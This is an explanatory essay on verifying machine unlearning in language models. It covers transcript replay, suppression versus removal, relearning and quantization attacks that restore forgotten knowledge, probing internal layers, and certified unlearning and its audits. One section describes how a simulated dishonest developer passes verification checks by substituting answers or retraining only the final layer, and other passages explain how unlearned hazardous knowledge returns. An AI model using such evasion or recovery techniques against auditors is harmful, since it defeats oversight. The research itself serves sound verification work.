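The unlearning run starts from a checkpoint that already contains whatever the model learned earlier. Even a complete replay of the run would show the verifier only what the developer did to that checkpoint, not how it was produced. If the developer had trained two versions of the model, one of them with extra material that it never declared, it could run the same unlearning procedure on either, and the replay would match the developer's reported result in both cases.

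Liu and Sharma face this problem because their system allows fine-tuning. They require the verifier to have the initial weights and optimizer state, but make no claim about what those contain. They assume that an inspection would reveal any large amount of undeclared information hidden there, which is a strong assumption for a model with 405 billion parameters.

Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, so that a developer can't present a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. An unlearning run always starts from a trained model, so the developer could submit it only as the last part of a transcript that goes back to the original random weights.

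If a verifier only needs to confirm that the developer applied the unlearning procedure to an already released model, it can compare the starting weights with a hash published at release. For a model with public weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, anyone can compute that hash. The developer can also reset the optimizer state to zero before unlearning, so nothing can be hidden there and the starting checkpoint shrinks to the 810 gigabytes of weights.

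The developer also needs evidence about pretraining to show that the starting model was never trained on some other dataset, or that a rollback began before the forget set first appeared. The verifier would then have to run the $1 million pretraining check in addition to the $6,400 replay, and that check would still miss a single false segment 99% of the time.

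## What tests of the finished model show after a faithful unlearning run

If a verifier replays every step of an approximate unlearning run and every checkpoint matches, the verifier knows which procedure the developer applied, but not whether the knowledge is absent (claim 5). An unlearning procedure optimizes a numerical objective, which a model can often meet while the information stays in its weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. They class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression.

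### From the loss function to the transcript

Gradient ascent shows how this can happen. It reverses the usual training step, so the model's loss rises on the forget set. The loss on a known answer is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token in turn.

In TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, an answer that gives an author's full name might have eight tokens of stock opening and two for the name. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the average loss is 0.11. Gradient ascent might lower the probability of each opening token to 1% and leave the name tokens at 90%. The average loss would rise to 3.7, which looks like thorough forgetting. The model would stop giving the name, but only because it no longer writes the opening, so anything that restores the opening will also bring back the name.

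Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) measured a milder form of this imbalance in real unlearning runs. During unlearning, the loss on the stock phrasing grew faster than the loss on the names. They attribute this to the repetitive wording of TOFU's questions and answers, which concentrates most of the change on the phrasing.

A full replay of the run in the example would establish claims 1 to 3 for the unlearning steps. The verifier would know the starting checkpoint, the records and learning rate used in each step, and that the run produced the released weights. Claim 4, that the forget set is absent from the chain, would be false, because every unlearning step and part of the original training used the forget set. The verifier could also confirm that the loss rose to 3.7, but the loss can rise that far while the name tokens stay at 90%.

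Other methods also leave open whether the model still stores the facts. RMU, for example, trains the model until hazardous text produces internal activations that point in an arbitrary direction. The later layers can't use these activations, so the model answers badly, but the training objective doesn't require the stored facts to disappear.

A faithful run may also have almost no effect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 methods by how much each one changed the sensitivity of the loss to individual weights. On Llama 3.1 8B and the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, RMU changed this measure by 7% on the forget text, while three other methods changed it by less than 0.1%. A verifier could replay any of these runs perfectly. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that even a large change shows only that the model's structure changed, so it doesn't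 prove that the knowledge is gone.

### What returns after brief fine-tuning

A relearning test checks for suppressed knowledge by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model on other data, then asking about the forget set again. It is most informative when the new data don't contain the answers, since any model could otherwise learn them during fine-tuning.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. One contained other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born, and included their names. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. A name counted as recovered only if the model gave it in full.

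After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first dataset recovered none of the ten names, even though the dataset contained them. Fine-tuning on the second dataset recovered them after a few steps. That dataset contained none of the names, so they must have come from the model's weights. Similar wording had restored the stock phrasing, as in the example above.

When the team reworded the forget set's questions in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps were enough to prevent any names from returning in the same test. A verifier who sees the transcript could check for this variety, but would have to know that it matters.

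Researchers disagree about how closely the new data must resemble the forget set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, found that training on more relevant data recovered more of the unlearned material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues object that the more relevant datasets were sometimes larger and so gave the model more training steps. When they equalized the steps and took the best score reached during training, meaningless "lorem ipsum" text recovered about as much Harry Potter trivia as descriptions of Harry Potter did. This result is weaker than the one about names, because the score measures word overlap with the original model's answers, so restored phrasing can raise it even if no facts are restored.

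Other experiments suggest that the relevance of the data does matter for some methods. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studied models with redirected activations, a few samples related to the forget set fully restored the lost knowledge, but irrelevant samples did not. Samples from one WMDP subject also restored knowledge of another. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can withstand fine-tuning on the retain set alone, yet return most of the forgotten content when the fine-tuning data also include the forget set. The model may have learned some of that content again from the forget set rather than recovered it. Still, a failed attempt to recover knowledge with one dataset is weak evidence that other data would also fail.

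Two studies suggest why recovery is so easy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that standard methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and that fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, in small networks whose workings researchers can read directly, fine-tuning on unrelated data moved the weights almost straight back along the path that erasure had taken.

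Some unlearning methods resist relearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested the JensUn method on facts about five topics. After fine-tuning on two of the topics, the model answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a related test, the score for a competing method designed to resist relearning rose to 58%. Replay would have confirmed a faithful run of either method.

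### What returns after compression

Companies often compress a finished model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. This can undo unlearning, even though it adds no data and involves no further training. In 2024, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reported that unlearned models which had kept their general abilities retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to four bits.

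*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces much of this to rounding during unlearning. In BF16, numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If an unlearning step would move a weight of 0.02 by 0.00001, the program rounds the result back to the old value. This happens at every step, so even a thousand steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged.

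During unlearning with the software for MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, 83% of the weights never changed. The changes were concentrated in weights smaller than about 0.004, where BF16 numbers are closer together. Some four-bit formats round these small weights to zero or to a few values near it, which erases most of the effect of unlearning and leaves a model close to the original.

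Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing only the rounding. They replaced ordinary rounding to the nearest number with random rounding, which goes up or down with probabilities that make the result correct on average. They trained Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles three times with each method, then compressed it and scored how closely it reproduced the forgotten text. After ten passes through the data, the score was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with random rounding, but by then the model trained with random rounding had forgotten more than it should. When they stopped both runs earlier, compression raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 points with random rounding.

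The model still scored 49.4 on factual questions about the forgotten articles before compression, and 48.4 after compression with ordinary rounding. It had stopped reproducing the text but could still give much of the information the articles reported.

An exact replay would reproduce all of this rounding and match perfectly. But a verifier can still spot the problem from the transcript. Yuan and Yuan recommend counting how many weights changed during unlearning, which a verifier can do by comparing the first and last checkpoints. The transcript must also record the number format, because one popular unlearning program stores weights in BF16 on a single GPU but in a more precise format on several.

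A retrained model is a useful control for these tests. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression changed the retrained model's score for reproducing the news articles from 20.3 to 20.1, and raised the score of the model unlearned with the paper's own method from 1.1 to 5.8. That is still far below the original model's 57.3, so the method withstood compression well. However, its scores were much lower than those of the retrained model, which never trained on the articles and scores above zero partly because any two news texts share some wording.

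### Reading the internal layers

Researchers can also look for information inside the model that never reaches its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder at each layer to turn the model's activations into text, then tested each decoder on parts of the forget set it had not trained on. The decoders could still recover sensitive content after several unlearning methods were applied on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The paper concludes that these methods mainly make the model's output stage insensitive to the information.

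*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some forgotten answers without training the model. It used data about other authors to calculate a direction in the model's activations, then added that direction to them while the unlearned model was answering. The result measures the worst case because the paper used the strength that recovered the most.

The earlier paper *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and Zhou, 2024) looked for traces in the weights themselves by reconstructing training images from models before and after unlearning. Some fine-tuning methods seemed to strengthen the trace of the images they were meant to remove.

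Tests that use a decoder to look for deleted information need a comparison with a model retrained on only the retain set, because the decoder may also recover information that the retain set teaches. A decoder that finds nothing doesn't prove deletion. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied very small networks in which the researchers knew exactly which feature the network should stop reporting. The network's output for that feature could fall almost to zero while a decoder could still read the feature from inside the network, and stronger decoders found information that weaker ones missed. The researchers warn that large language models may behave differently.

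### When the developer controls the answers

All of these tests assume that the verifier is examining the real model, but many proposed checks rely on answers that the developer supplies. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed how easily a dishonest developer can satisfy such checks. It tested three of them on image classifiers: accuracy on the forget set, membership inference (which predicts whether the model trained on a record), and a comparison of the model's outputs before and after unlearning.

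When asked to unlearn a whole class of images, the simulated developer retrained only the final layer. When asked to unlearn individual images, the developer left the model unchanged and substituted a plausible answer whenever someone submitted one of them. Neither method changed the model's internal representations. These deceptions passed 97.0% of the checks for whole classes and 97.7% for individual images.

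The alternative test from Zhou and colleagues compares the internal activations of the original and submitted models to check whether the activations changed more on the forget set than on similar retained images. It accepted 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected at least 99.5% of the deceptions.

The test was worse at detecting incomplete unlearning. When the developer unlearned only three-quarters of the requested data, the test accepted 84% of submissions for whole classes and 65% of those for individual images. It also needs a trustworthy system to run both models and report their activations. Even then, a change in the activations may reflect only suppression, as the fine-tuning and compression results show.

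Process evidence would expose both deceptions. In the first case, a transcript would show that only the final layer changed. In the second, a verifier who obtained the weights, checked their hash and ran them independently would see the model's own answers instead of the substituted ones.

### Unlearning with a statistical guarantee

For some methods, a verified process does support a conclusion about the finished model. Certified unlearning methods come with a proof that the result is statistically close to that of training without the forget set. The definition uses two numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, it requires

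probability that the unlearned model is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that the reference model is in S + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. The reference model comes from a training procedure that uses only the retain set. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. With ε = 10, it can be 22,000 times likelier, so the guarantee is weak.

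One such method dates from a 2020 paper by Guo and colleagues, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026). It takes a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope to estimate where the new minimum lies:

new weights = old weights − gradient on the retain set ÷ curvature

In the one-weight model, the fully trained weight is 5.5. To remove G, the developer computes the average gradient over the other seven records, which is 0.93. The curvature is 1, so the developer subtracts 0.93 from the weight and gets 4.57, exactly what full retraining gives. For most losses, this step only brings the weight near the new minimum, so the developer adds random noise to hide the remaining gap. If the gap is at most 0.01, the standard formula for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.1.

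The proof needs a limit on that gap, which usually means assuming that the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), with a single lowest point. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that nobody has verified these assumptions for widely used models such as transformers. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier methods for non-convex models still assume a smooth loss, and need to know how smooth it is to set the amount of noise.

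Their own method avoids both assumptions by limiting the size of the weights or updates, adding noise, and then training on the retain set. The limit caps how far apart two models can be, whatever they learned before, so the developer can calculate how much noise will hide the difference. The limit and the noise also damage what the model learned from the retain set, and the final training has to repair that damage.

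Replay fits certified unlearning well because the guarantee depends on whether the developer followed the algorithm with the right settings. But replaying noisy steps requires the seed that produced the noise, and anyone who has the seed can subtract the noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold against the verifier or anyone else who obtains the transcript. It also doesn't cover the earlier checkpoints. As with the order of the data, a fixed rule should determine the seed.

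### Auditing the guarantee

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) introduces a test that can show that a claimed ε is too low. The auditor divides the possible forget data into batches and randomly includes half of them in training. The program trains a model and then unlearns those batches. The auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were used in training. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be little better than chance. The success rate over many runs gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

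The main tests used a small image classifier on CIFAR-100. The forget set was either a random 10% of the images or a set drawn largely from different classes than the retain set. These are the lower bounds for three methods that have no valid proof for this kind of network.

| Method | Random forget set | Forget set from different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Training further on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
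| Gradient ascent, then the retain set | 79.5 | 86 |
| Update based on curvature, plus noise | 142.5 | 10 |

A bound of 80 gives no useful guarantee, since e^80 is a 35-digit number. The curvature method's proof covers only convex losses, and the network's loss isn't convex. A developer could truthfully call this method certified and supply a perfect transcript of it, even though the certificate wouldn't apply to the model.

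For the method from Koloskova and colleagues, run with settings its proof allows, the lower bound was about zero. This doesn't confirm the guarantee, because the bound was also about zero when the target ε was 100,000, which provides no meaningful guarantee. The auditor may have been too weak to detect the remaining influence.

The comparison with the other methods is uneven too. The auditor tested the others with 4,500 separate images but tested the certified method with six batches of 750, because smaller batches would have left too little signal. By the paper's formula, even guessing all six batches correctly in each of the 100 runs would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2, so the test could not have produced a figure like 80 for the certified method.

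The auditor tests an algorithm through fresh runs and never examines the released model. This fits Thudi and colleagues' argument that outsiders can audit only algorithms. Replay can then show that the developer used the audited algorithm. But the audit has to match the model and data closely. On Shakespeare's text, the lower bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17. Each audit of an uncertified method also took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which would cost $6 billion for a $100 million model.

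### Models that never used the forget set

Even a perfect certificate, with ε and δ both zero, guarantees only that the model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set. That model may still produce the forgotten content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs showing the character. When prompted for Mickey Mouse, the model produced a recognisable likeness.

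They also describe how a model could reveal someone's health status without having trained on that person's records. A user supplies the person's address and other details, and the model infers their health status from what it learned about similar people. Preventing every such inference would require removing a lot of data that nobody asked to have deleted.

For the same reason, an exact replay of retraining does not by itself show how the model behaves. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting from the bit-for-bit matches, partly because the tests did not include a matching model trained only on the retained records.

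Leaving data out of training can have a more lasting effect than unlearning it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use the information if it was in the prompt. A verified list of training data would therefore be useful evidence for a safety claim, provided the filter caught the relevant text and the verifier also tested the model.

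### When the process itself matters

Tests of the finished model aren't sufficient on their own, even though replay has weaknesses. A test covers only the questions, fine-tuning data or compression formats that the verifier tries. *SMI* (2026) argues that audits based on membership inference have unavoidable errors, because a model that has unlearned a record may not respond to it as it would to a record it was never trained on. A verifier also can't tell from a low score on the forget set whether the developer retrained the model or only suppressed its answers.

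That difference may decide whether a company has met some legal duties. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if someone objects that a company used their data without consent, training a new model without the data might be enough. The new model might still infer things about them from other people's data, but this may not matter if the company had consent to use those data. Evidence for claim 4 would then address the complaint directly, while a test of the model's answers might be irrelevant.

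Other duties concern what people can see. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to keep certain links out of search results in EU countries, but the ruling didn't necessarily require deleting the underlying data. Suppression can satisfy such a duty, and testing the output is the natural way to check for it.

A transcript of approximate unlearning doesn't show what users can still get out of the model. It also wouldn't satisfy a law that requires certain data to be removed from the training set, because the developer never retrained the model without them.
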